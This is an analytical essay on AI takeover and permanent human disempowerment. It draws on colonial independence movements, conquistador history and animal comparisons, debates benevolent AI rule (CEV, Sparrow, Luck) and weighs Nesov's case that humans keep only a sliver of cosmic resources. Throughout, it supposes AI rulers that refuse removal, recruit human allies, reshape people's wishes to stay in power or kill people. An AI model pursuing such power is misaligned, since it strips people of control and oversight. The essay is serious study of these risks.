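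A campaign's goal also affects its chances. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* reports that none of the nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. People who asked their AI rulers only for a territory of their own might therefore struggle to get it, even though the request seems modest. Human rulers have given up overseas colonies much more readily than land they regarded as part of their own country.

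Revolutions have become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extends the data to 2019 and finds similar long-run success rates of 51% for nonviolent revolutions and 26% for violent ones, but since 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones have succeeded. One possible reason is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010, and recent campaigns have relied too heavily on demonstrations and too little on strikes and mass disobedience.

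Strikes put pressure on rulers by withholding labor that rulers need. If AI systems did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, though people could still demonstrate to show rulers that they were angry.

### Which routes AI would close

AI rulers would need far less human cooperation than any government in these data. They would have no human soldiers or officials who could desert them, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a human dictator with obedient AI systems would not face desertion either. Kulveit and colleagues note that democratic states also rely on most people to keep order and pay taxes voluntarily, cooperation that an AI ruler with its own factories and police could do without.

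AI may replace human soldiers before any AI takeover. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders competing with other countries will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper. The paper raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow human disobedience. If they can't, a country could lose the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, even while its government is still entirely human.

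People whose work is no longer needed could still cause disruption by blocking roads or damaging power lines. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud expects unemployed citizens to have time for activism and AI systems to help them. He thinks governments would respond by restricting their freedom. Governments now have a reason to let people move about freely, because people have to get to work. An AI ruler wouldn't have that reason, so it might respond to disruption with closer confinement instead of concessions.

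Subject peoples have also caught up by learning their rulers' technology. The Haitian rebels fought with European weapons. Japan avoided conquest in a similar way. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and half a century later it defeated Russia with a modern navy. This works because any human child can learn what another human knows. If AI systems were far ahead only because they had better factories, people might be able to copy the factories. But copying them wouldn't close the gap if the systems also thought thousands of times faster and could duplicate their best scientists at will.

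People could try to close the gap with AI by changing themselves, for example by linking their brains to computers or becoming digital minds. Bostrom's definition of humanity would include them, so this could count as humanity regaining power. But Duvenaud thinks animals have always had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, and fears that competition will put humans in the same position. An AI ruler that meant to stay in power would also have a strong reason to stop people from enhancing themselves to its level.

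Help from a ruler's rivals would be more likely to remain available under AI rule. Spain armed some of the Haitian rebels to weaken France, and the British navy later cut off French supplies. AI systems might also fight each other, but the rebels were useful to Spain because they could fight, and a human army would be of little use to an AI system at war with another. People would have to hope that their territory mattered for some other reason, or that an AI ruler would lose a war and not be replaced by another, as happened to all three of Poland's rulers within about a year.

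Opinion among the rulers could also change. In 1960, the UN General Assembly declared that all peoples had a right to self-determination, and by then many people in the colonial powers agreed. AI systems trained on human writing would know the arguments against slavery and empire, and some might care about them. Arguments push opinion in a particular direction, unlike the random drift in goals that could happen over a very long time. But they only work on listeners who already have some concern for the people affected, so this route depends largely on whether AI rulers would care even slightly about humans to begin with.

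Stephan and Chenoweth also mention that social, cultural, religious and linguistic differences between a movement and its opponents may reduce the movement's leverage. AI systems could speak every human language, but in most other ways they might differ more from their subjects than any human ruler has.

The last route is for control to become too expensive. East Timor was a huge drain on Indonesia's budget and a diplomatic embarrassment. AI rulers would need few resources to guard people, but they would also gain very little from ruling them, so a little resistance might be enough to make control not worth keeping. But, as Soares argues, killing people would be easier than guarding them. Colonial governments did sometimes massacre their subjects, but exterminating them would usually have destroyed the workforce that made the colony worth having.

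It also matters whether rulers can leave. The British could go home from India, and they did. Settlers in Australia and the United States stayed, did most of the work themselves or brought in others to do it, and soon outnumbered the original inhabitants, who never regained control of the country. White settlers also stayed in South Africa, but they were a minority and depended on Black workers, whose strikes and boycotts helped to end apartheid. If this pattern holds, AI systems that ran their own industry on Earth would be much more like the settlers of Australia than the British in India. They might move on to other stars, but they would not need to take their factories with them.

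These routes also worked together. Haiti's independence depended on an army of former slaves, a European war, a revolution in France and an epidemic. Moral objections to colonial rule probably had more effect once colonies had become expensive to hold. If AI closes the routes that depended on labour and learning, the remaining routes may be weaker than they were in the past, because they would have to work without the others.

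### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, uses an earlier stage of this history, European conquest, as a precedent for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with even fewer men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa and other key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

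Kokotajlo argues that these cases show an invader doesn't have to be stronger than everybody else combined. The conquerors had better weapons, but not overwhelmingly better ones. Kokotajlo thinks they also had more experience of conquest and diplomacy, which helped them find allies and exploit local conflicts. An AI system might similarly take over with a modest advantage and a good understanding of which humans to recruit.

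The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors is that disease helped them win. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox, which killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, as much as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso. This is a fair reply, but Afonso took ports rather than empires, so it leaves open whether Cortés and Pizarro would have won against healthy opponents. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given after reading some history books, Kokotajlo says his overall opinion hasn't changed.

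Humans who get help from a friendly AI faction could still end up under its control. Local allies made up most of the army that defeated the Aztecs, and Cortés then placed them under Spanish authority too.

If the conquests are good evidence that AI could take power, the later independence movements might also be evidence that humans could regain it. An obvious reply is that colonisers and colonised, unlike humans and AI, were the same species and had similar minds. Duvenaud similarly says that people are roughly equal in intelligence and power, and that even a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann didn't take over the Earth.

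This reply weakens the hope of recovery more than it weakens Kokotajlo's argument. If a small advantage was enough for conquest, a larger one should make conquest easier. But recovery often depended on the advantage being small, because subjects had to learn what their rulers knew, do work their rulers needed and persuade people who could imagine being in their place. Cortés can therefore be a precedent for AI takeover even if Mexican independence is not a precedent for what would follow. The comparison with Cortés is also imperfect, because the Spanish could eat local food and travel on foot, whereas early AI systems would need power stations and computers that people could switch off.

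### Humans and other animals

People who find the colonial comparison too hopeful often point to animals instead. Dung compares humans under AI rule to chimpanzees, and Bostrom has compared them to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff turns this and other comparisons into rough probabilities. He chooses a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, and works out how often those events ended badly. That frequency is a starting point that can be adjusted in light of other arguments. The table gives Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for the first fifty years.

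| Reference class | Extinction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% of other species | 6% of resources |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% chance | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% of resources |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% chance | 14% chance of transforming society |

Combining these and a few other classes in different ways gives an average chance of about 0.03% to 4% that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The average share of current human resources that AI would control is 16–26%. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two.

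The estimate depends heavily on what each class includes. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out in the millennia after humans arrived. But Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average over all eight is about 6%. Over some 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. A footnote quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence evidently doesn't always bring control, though the one species with general intelligence did gain it.

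Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and its figures for control are weak evidence about whether that control is permanent. A government can control a fifth of a country's resources and still answer to its voters. The exercise also has no figures, for any of its classes, on how often the losing side got its resources back.

Animals under human power have almost never regained power by their own efforts. People needed the labour of workhorses, but the horses couldn't agree to withhold it until they got better terms. Animals also couldn't learn human technology or bargain with people. Their gains have come almost entirely from changes in human opinion. In 1982, for example, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and several whale populations have since grown. The whales became safer but gained no say over shipping or fishing. Similarly,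 most people who want to protect gorillas don't propose to let them decide how humans use the land around them. If AI rulers came to care about humans in this way, people might live well and still never regain power.

Unlike animals, humans can understand what has happened to them, keep records of it, and make agreements and arguments that an AI system would understand. They would also have built the AI systems that rule them, or those systems' predecessors, and might have left some trace of human values in them. None of this guarantees that humans could regain power, but it makes comparing their position to that of animals under human rule too pessimistic if the gap in ability is modest.

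The better comparison would probably change over time. AI systems just strong enough to take over might resemble a colonial power, still needing human workers and having weaknesses that people could find. After another century of improvement, they would be more like humans among gorillas. The Poles could wait 123 years for their rulers to fall because those rulers were human and never gained that kind of advantage over them.

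## Whether benevolent AI rule counts as disempowerment

Suppose an AI controls everything, understands what humans value and provides it, and nobody can remove it. Serious diseases are gone, towns get the bridges and hospitals they need, and distant galaxies are filling with the kinds of lives people would have wanted there. If a million people march to demand that the AI step down, it listens and explains why it won't, then remains in power. Unlike the opening case, this one specifies what the ruler wants and what it does with the rest of the universe.

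Whether humans are disempowered here is a separate question from whether a catastrophe has occurred. In Bales's terms, people aren't incapacitated, because they can all build good lives. They are probably dominated, since nothing would stop the AI from ignoring their interests if its goals changed. It is less clear whether they are disenfranchised. Their values determine what the AI does, but having its goals modeled on their values may be too passive to count as influence.

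A world under benevolent AI rule could be a great success when judged by how much value is lost, unless a large share of the future's value depended on people governing themselves. Bales mostly avoids judging how bad disempowerment is, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control over a society differs from a society losing democratic control.

### Rule by a faithful agent

If what matters is that human values shape the future, an AI that faithfully acts on those values achieves this, even if humans are not in charge. Someone who goes abroad and leaves their garden to a gardener hasn't lost much if the gardener plants what they would have planted. But the AI has to follow human values, not just happen to share them, so if people had cared more about solitude and less about music, it would have to shape the future differently.

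The best-known proposal for such an agent is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity, roughly like this:

1. The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
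2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up longer together. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of a hatred that he hopes to outgrow, the murder drops out.
3. It keeps track of how unreliable each prediction is. A wish might be unpredictable or self-contradictory, or so far from what the person thinks now that they couldn't understand it.
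4. It acts where these wishes strongly agree. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, and preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about.
5. If humanity's extrapolated wish is for a different system, or for none, the AI rewrites itself or shuts down.

When he published the essay, Yudkowsky already doubted whether the starting design should include the rules in the fourth step, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

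The proposal counts only the wishes of people alive when the AI starts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of it, also refers to "currently existing humans". Later generations, animals and digital minds have a say only if the original group's extrapolated wishes give them one. The programmers get no extra votes, but they choose the method of extrapolation, and Yudkowsky accepts that their choice could make a huge difference.

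A 2023 note by Yudkowsky on the Arbital page gives an example, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the AI settles disagreements by simulating a negotiation, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the negotiation fails. If 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, failure has an expected value of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

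An empty universe is worth 0, so the other 99% would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for not creating hell. A procedure that looks fair because everyone has an equal chance could therefore leave a tiny, vicious minority in control of the future.

CEV also allows people's extrapolated wishes (what they would choose) to override their immediate decisions, though Yudkowsky says those decisions count for something. He expects this to be temporary, because as people become wiser, their decisions should come to match their extrapolated wishes, and direct voting can take over. Until then, he guesses, the AI would provide "emergency first aid" and perhaps a few background rules that worked like laws of nature, without running people's lives.

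Yudkowsky denies that CEV would hand humanity's destiny to an "external god". In a mailing-list message from June 2004, he adds that if the AI works correctly, the collective volition itself makes the decisions about the AI's code. It isn't something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy. On this view, humanity rules itself through an unusual mechanism rather than being ruled by the AI.

The marchers would find it hard to tell the difference. They demand that the AI step down, and it answers that they would want it to stay if they knew more. Yudkowsky wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to be following Fred's wishes while Fred protested. He thinks different precautions apply to AI, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. Even so, the marchers would have to trust the AI's answer. The only actual human veto Yudkowsky considers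 is a "Last Judge", who might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI is irrevocably in charge.

Yudkowsky doesn't think a ruler's kindness is enough. He says the future of humankind is lost in *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and danger but care nothing for their liberty. If people deeply value being able to remove their rulers, even a benevolent AI that can't be removed doesn't provide everything they value. The idea of such a ruler giving people everything they value is consistent only if they care little about this power, or care about it less than about what they would lose by having it.

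### Sparrow's argument from freedom

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster however kind the computers were, because even well-treated pets aren't free.

The argument uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judge those interests. A dog with the run of the house is still dominated, because its owner could shut the door at any time. Taxes in a well-run democracy interfere with people without dominating them, because citizens can challenge the tax and vote out the government.

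Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Asking people what they want and then doing it would not make them free either, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful have to justify what they do and people can stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but the usual reason for worrying about superintelligence is that people couldn't overthrow it.

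An AI that never wanted to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. Sparrow accepts that people would stay free if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a system limited in this way would be a genuine agent. The AI's fixed idea of people's interests might also come to differ from their own.

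Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People under a superintelligence would have reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to their owners, and might find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. This argument seems right if the AI's kindness is in doubt, but it is weaker if people know that the AI will always treat them well, because they would then have little reason to fear or flatter it. The complaint about status would still apply, which is that they live well only because the AI allows it.

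Sparrow considers that complaint enough to call the future dystopian and to recommend reconsidering AI research, but he doesn't compare the loss with extinction. He also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. A reader could therefore accept that the benevolent ruler dominates humanity but deny that this is an existential catastrophe, for example because they think freedom makes up only a tenth of the future's value.

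### Humans who no longer matter to events

Yudkowsky makes a different complaint in *Amputation of Destiny*, a post about the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its people are beautiful and healthy, have everything they need and usually live about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its major ships and population centres.

Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children supposedly save Narnia, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats the witch, and the children contribute little. The Minds likewise "don't need the humans, and yet the humans need to be needed", Yudkowsky writes. The Culture's people look for meaning in helping less advanced civilisations, but a Mind could do this work better and faster.

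He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to take over as the main characters. He would like people to grow into Minds themselves at a pace that suits them, so he isn't objecting to greater intelligence itself. But he doesn't want to create conscious superintelligences on his own authority and so decide for everyone else that humanity's time as the main character is over. He links this to CEV, which leaves such decisions open.

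An arrangement can answer much of Sparrow's objection without answering Yudkowsky's, and vice versa. If the Culture's people could vote to dismiss the Minds, they would be much freer in Sparrow's sense, but the Minds would still do everything important until they were dismissed. A superintelligence that prevented extinction and otherwise left people alone would answer much of Yudkowsky's objection, since people could make their own history. Sparrow would still call them unfree, because the superintelligence could interfere whenever it liked.

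Commenters on the post raise two difficulties. One thinks the Culture's people do need the Minds, because ambitious humans would otherwise seize power by force, as they have throughout history. Another points out that if people could grow into Minds, somebody would want to do it immediately and would then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Preventing this would mean limiting how fast people could improve themselves, which would also seriously restrict their freedom.

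The objection also describes humanity as a single character, and Millidge doubts that most people live by that viewpoint. Someone who raises a child under the benevolent ruler still matters a great deal to that child. But if the AI would always be the better teacher, doctor and confidant, it might displace people in their private lives too. An AI that understood what people value would presumably avoid this, so the objection may be partly about rulers that don't understand people well enough.

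*The Culture novels as a dystopia* gives a harsher reading, in which the Minds rule through physical strength and surveillance and have locked in the values they held when the Culture began. If this reading is right, Sparrow's objection applies to them too. It illustrates how people could live comfortably under unchecked power, though novels can't show how such a society would turn out.

### Physics, courts and parents

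People already live under constraints they didn't choose and can't remove, such as gravity and ageing. Yudkowsky treats ageing as a background rule that an AI could replace with a better one. People don't feel oppressed by physics, so perhaps they needn't feel oppressed by an AI that works the same way.

The usual reply is that domination requires an agent with a will, and gravity, for example, can't decide to treat someone worse tomorrow. This reply could help defenders of AI rule, because a mindless AI that applied a few fixed rules might not dominate anyone either. But such an AI would apply its rules even if they turned out to be bad, and people would be living under the decisions of whoever wrote them.

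Courts make their own decisions, and a losing party can't simply refuse to obey, but people can appeal, legislatures can change the law, and new judges replace old ones. A benevolent AI ruler might also hear appeals, and might decide them more fairly than any human court, but people could appeal only to the AI itself.

The best comparison for defenders of benevolent AI rule is parents' power over their children. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing this power would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. Luck uses this only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and doesn't claim that adults are like children. Children also grow up, and a parent would have to give a very good reason for still controlling a healthy forty-year-old.

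Luck's main argument is that Sparrow's reasoning would also count against God. A perfectly good God would be benevolent, impossible to overthrow, unable to want anything wicked, and far more powerful than humans. If an AI with these features would still dominate people, so would God. Anyone who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument, though a reader who hopes there is no God can accept the conclusion.

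Luck rejects the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. In Luck's example, humans become so decadent and fearful that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that stopped them would, on this view, be better than one that could never act against their wishes. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, with as much freedom as is compatible with an AI stepping in when that is right.

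The example is a persuasive case for an AI that prevents atrocities, but not for one that runs everything. It also assumes that the AI is right about when to intervene, which the people it overrules would have no way to check. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

### Whether people could agree to it

Agreement seems like an easy way to make AI rule legitimate. Humanity might vote by a large majority for a benevolent AI ruler, just as the players in Bales's example agreed to let their basketball coach decide for them.

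The vote's significance would depend largely on when it took place. If AI systems already wrote the news and advised most voters, a 90% majority might show only how persuasive the systems were. Bales mentions that one way to exercise power is to shape people's beliefs and desires to suit the powerful. A vote means much more if people hold it before the AI could influence them and the AI would have accepted a refusal.

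Even a free vote binds people who didn't take part. With lifespans like today's, almost everyone alive a century later would live under a ruler they hadn't chosen. The same is true of old constitutions, but people can usually amend those. If the AI greatly extended lives, the original voters might still be alive, though after five hundred years some would probably regret their choice.

CEV is meant to avoid the problem by relying on what people would agree to. This could in principle cover people who were never asked, but hypothetical agreement is weaker than actual agreement. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have agreed, but has to stop if the patient wakes up and refuses. Yudkowsky worries about binding the future and wants a system that can replace itself. But he guesses that its successor would have a bill of rights, which might be permanent even if people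 later changed their minds.

### Changing one feature at a time

None of these writers goes through the following variants, so most of the verdicts in the table are inferences from their arguments. Each variant changes only one feature of the original case.

| Variant | Bales: are humans disenfranchised? | Sparrow: are humans unfree? | Yudkowsky: is this acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can remove the AI | No, if they really could | No, if they can also challenge its decisions | Better, but it may still overshadow people |
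| People chose it by vote, for good | Probably, after the vote | Yes | Better than a few programmers deciding |
| It rules for a fixed term | Probably, until the term ends | Yes, until the term ends | Close to his own proposal |
| It only prevents disasters | Mostly not | Yes | Close to his own proposal |
| It slowly changes what people want | Probably | Yes, and they may not notice | No, unless they would endorse the change |

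Sparrow cares most about whether people can remove the AI, but they have to be able to do it in practice. An off switch would be of little use if people couldn't live without the AI, or if the AI could talk any majority out of using it. Sparrow also thinks a superintelligence could thwart any attempt to limit its power, so he would probably doubt that this variant could exist. Luck might even consider the off switch a drawback, because the decadent humans could switch the AI off before attacking the aliens.

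A fixed term matters most to whether AI rule is a catastrophe, because a loss of power that ends on schedule usually wouldn't count as one. But people couldn't enforce the handover. Yudkowsky's proposal sets no date for it, and people would regain power once they were wise enough to use it. An AI that understood people well might judge this correctly, but human rulers have often said that their subjects weren't ready yet.

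An AI that only prevented disasters would leave people with most of their power and let them shape most of their own history. How much power they kept would depend on what counted as a disaster. An engineered plague clearly would. If the AI also blocked risky research, unwise marriages and elections that might go badly, it would gradually come to rule people after all.

The argument for the faithful agent requires human values to shape the AI's actions, so an AI that changes what people want undermines it. An AI that had to keep people satisfied could build better homes, or it could make people fond of the homes they had, which might take far fewer resources. Pettit's eyeball test wouldn't detect this, since it relies on people having an accurate sense of whether they are dominated. In Arbital's account of CEV, whether a change of values is progress depends on whether it comes from learning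 facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. This criterion is more useful than a ban on influence, since good teachers also change what people want.

### Why Carlsmith's argument leaves some of these cases out

Carlsmith's final premise covers only unintended disempowerment. If people freely voted for the benevolent ruler and it did what they had asked, its power would be intended, so neither the premise nor his 95% probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe would apply. The argument also doesn't cover AI rule for a fixed term, because the loss of power isn't permanent, or the AI that only prevents disasters, because people keep most of their power.

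The word "unintended" is less clear when people disagree. Suppose a company deliberately builds an AI to rule the world kindly and forever, without asking anyone else. Under the usual definition of AI takeover, only the builders' intentions matter, so this isn't a takeover, even though eight billion people never agreed to it and Sparrow's objection applies in full.

An AI ruler can also move from one side of the line to the other. If the AI that people voted for began to reshape their wishes to keep its position, and nobody had meant it to, this would be the kind of unintended power-seeking that worries Carlsmith. Conversely, an AI might seize power against its builders' wishes and then rule excellently. This would fall under the premise, and on a definition based only on lost value it would be a counterexample, which Carlsmith's remaining 5% allows for.

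## Whether keeping a small share of cosmic resources is still a catastrophe

An AI that cared only slightly about humans might give them an excellent home and keep almost everything else. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that the present course of AI development will probably lead to something like this. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will probably care about humanity at least slightly. People wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it was safe and trivially cheap, and systems trained on human writing might treat humans the same way.
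2. Once AI is far ahead, saving humanity is that cheap.
3. A superintelligence has no use for humans, so it has no reason to make them suffer. Farm animals suffer because people profit from the process that hurts them.
4. A superintelligence can supply know-how at almost no cost, so it would make human life about as good as the allotted resources permit. This could include leaving people some problems to solve for themselves.
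5. Matter and energy remain scarce even for a superintelligence, so it has a reason to keep nearly all of them.

Powerlessness is then the one misfortune the AI systems would leave in place, because ending it would mean giving up resources they can't make more of. The small share also limits human development, since a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. Nobody living on the human share could ever become a mind as powerful as the rulers. Becoming digital wouldn't remove this limit, because Nesov counts any minds that develop out of present civilisation as part of humanity's future. Long after the last stars burn out, the share would run down, and people would have to live shorter lives or have fewer descendants.

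In the comments, Nesov estimates perhaps a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future warped against what people would want. That leaves about 77% for comfortable powerlessness. Nesov doesn't derive these numbers.

Nesov also thinks people could get far more by waiting, perhaps for a thousand years, before building superintelligence. He thinks humanity could reach roughly four billion galaxies. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies receding out of reach, a thousand-year delay would lose about 800 of them, while handing the universe to AI within ten years would lose nearly all of them.

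### Objections to Nesov's argument

One commenter calls this arrangement a very fragile equilibrium, because humans would die out if AI systems valued them a little less and would share power if AI systems valued them a little more. The range is probably wider than that. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of all resources, an AI willing to devote anywhere from a billionth to a hundredth would keep them alive but marginal. The greater worry is that an AI's concern for humans could easily fall below the lower limit.

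Another commenter worries, as Greenblatt does, that an impatient AI might not spare people in the first years. Nesov replies that a stingy AI could let everyone die and still rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. On this reasoning, humanity could have a comfortable future that no one alive today would see.

A third commenter repeats Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire who won't hand out $77. The commenter concedes that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the ocean floor for a museum, but says the people who benefit from such gifts don't choose them. Nesov replies that humanity as a whole would stand out more as a cause than any one person asking for money. The commenter suspects that humanity would matter to a superintelligence about as much as one person matters to a billionaire.

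The most hopeful objection is that intelligent beings needn't always want more. If AI systems were content with a few galaxies, humans could have the others. One reply is that greedy systems would outgrow modest ones. Against this, the heads of trillion-dollar companies are said to be generally less ruthless than warlords, which suggests that greed doesn't always win. Defenders of the reply answer that states and laws restrain these executives. The ceiling on human development may therefore depend on whether AI systems can restrain one another.

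### How much a billionth is

Millidge doubts that most people have much power to lose, and he is optimistic about how many resources they could keep. He estimates that the observable universe contains between 200 billion and a trillion galaxies. A billionth of that is 200 to 1,000 galaxies, which he thinks would support trillions of people in abundance for billions of years.

Most of those galaxies are out of reach, however. Because space is expanding, even a signal sent today at the speed of light could only ever reach about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. Nesov cites Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), *Eternity in six hours*, for the figure of four billion reachable galaxies, a billionth of which would be four galaxies.

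Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies differ. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives 20 billion. If galaxies average 100 billion stars, this fits the estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. The number also depends on travel speed. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes launched at 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light. A ship that maintained half the speed of light would get half as far as light and so reach only an eighth of the volume.

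The correction barely weakens Millidge's conclusion. Four galaxies contain about 400 billion stars, or 50 for each person alive today. If each star supports ten billion people, as Bostrom supposed, a few hundred stars would be enough for Millidge's trillions of people, and four galaxies would support 4 × 10²¹.

Millidge uses a billionth of cosmic resources as an example of a small share. He notes that rich countries spend up to about 30% of their income on welfare and about 0.1% on foreign aid, but warns against simply extrapolating from this to AI. If AI systems gave humans 0.1% of the reachable universe, humans would have four million galaxies.

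### Three ways value could grow with resources

Whether losing the rest is a catastrophe depends on how much value each additional star adds. Suppose humans keep *n* stars out of a reachable total of *N* = 4 × 10²⁰. The table compares three possible rules:

- Linear: the human share is worth *n* / *N* of the maximum.
- Logarithmic: it is worth log *n* / log *N*, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount.
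- Levelling off early: it is worth *n* / (*n* + 1), so a single star already provides half of the maximum.

| What humans keep | Linear | Logarithmic | Levelling off early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A thousandth (4 million galaxies) | 0.1% | 85% | almost 100% |
| A billionth (4 galaxies) | 0.0000001% | 56% | almost 100% |
| One star | almost 0% | 0% | 50% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that what AI systems do with the rest is worth nothing, that extinction is worth nothing, and that humans would otherwise have had everything. On those assumptions, keeping only a billionth is an existential catastrophe at both of Greaves's thresholds if value is linear in resources. If value is logarithmic, the loss is 44%, just short of the lower threshold. If value levels off early, almost nothing is lost.

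The linear rule suits the total view, because twice as many stars can support twice as many equally good lives. But it also implies that someone certain of getting four galaxies should give them up for any chance better than one in a billion of getting everything, even if losing the gamble meant human extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical for this kind of reason.

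The logarithmic rule would require at least a 56% chance before accepting that gamble, which is much closer to how people usually think about risk. It also resembles how people think about money, since a tenth house adds much less to a life than the first. But this may not hold for a civilisation, because additional stars could go to additional people, each of whom would get as much from their first star as anybody else did. Applying the logarithm to the whole civilisation requires assuming that the population stays fixed or that new happy lives matter less when many already exist.

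The 56% also depends on counting in stars. Counting in galaxies gives 6%, and counting in units of the sunlight Earth receives gives 70%. The choice of unit also determines which civilisation scores zero. If we count in stars, a thriving civilisation around one star is worth no more than extinction, which seems wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside rules like this one, under which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because they find rules with an upper limit more plausible.

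Nesov's ceiling would hardly matter if value levelled off early, both within a life and across a population. A good life might need health, friends, freedom and a few thousand years, with a trillion more years adding little. A hundred billion happy people would also have to be nearly as good as a hundred billion trillion. But then it would hardly matter if three of the four human galaxies stayed empty for ever, which anyone who thinks new happy lives make the world better will find hard to accept.

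### Whether most value is easy to reach

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a surviving civilisation would achieve most of the value open to it without deliberately aiming to. They take as their standard a future better than 99.99% of the likely ones, and call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as that. A moral view is "easygoing" if many likely futures pass this test and "fussy" if hardly any do. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy:

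- If value is linear, a mostly great future has to use most of the reachable universe, and use it in something close to the best way. The best experiences seem to be many times better than ordinary ones, so most ways of using a galaxy probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could provide.
- If there is a limit on the value of the entire universe, including any aliens beyond view, Earth's civilisation contributes such a tiny part that the curve is practically a straight line.
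- If there is a limit on how much good humanity can add, with a separate count for the bad, a single star system's worth of misery can be enough to stop a universe full of happy people from being mostly great.
- If good and bad cancel out before the limit applies, many futures pass. But two million galaxies, half blissful and half equally miserable, would then become mostly great with the addition of one pleasant solar system.

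A small human share is nearly harmless only if value levels off early as resources grow, and this list shows how much the result depends on the details. If good and bad count separately, four galaxies of happy lives aren't enough, because the AI systems would also have to cause almost no misery in the billions of galaxies they keep.

The essay also lowers the standard that disempowered humans have to meet. Suppose humans in charge of everything would achieve only 1% of the best possible future, while humans with a billionth of the resources would use them perfectly, thanks to superintelligent help. On the linear rule, the small share is then worth a ten-millionth of what humans would otherwise have achieved, which is still negligible. The lower standard makes a bigger difference for AI systems, which could much more easily match humans who achieved only 1%.

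A future that is hard to achieve can still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. People who controlled only four galaxies could also aim for the best future, but they could achieve it only within those galaxies.

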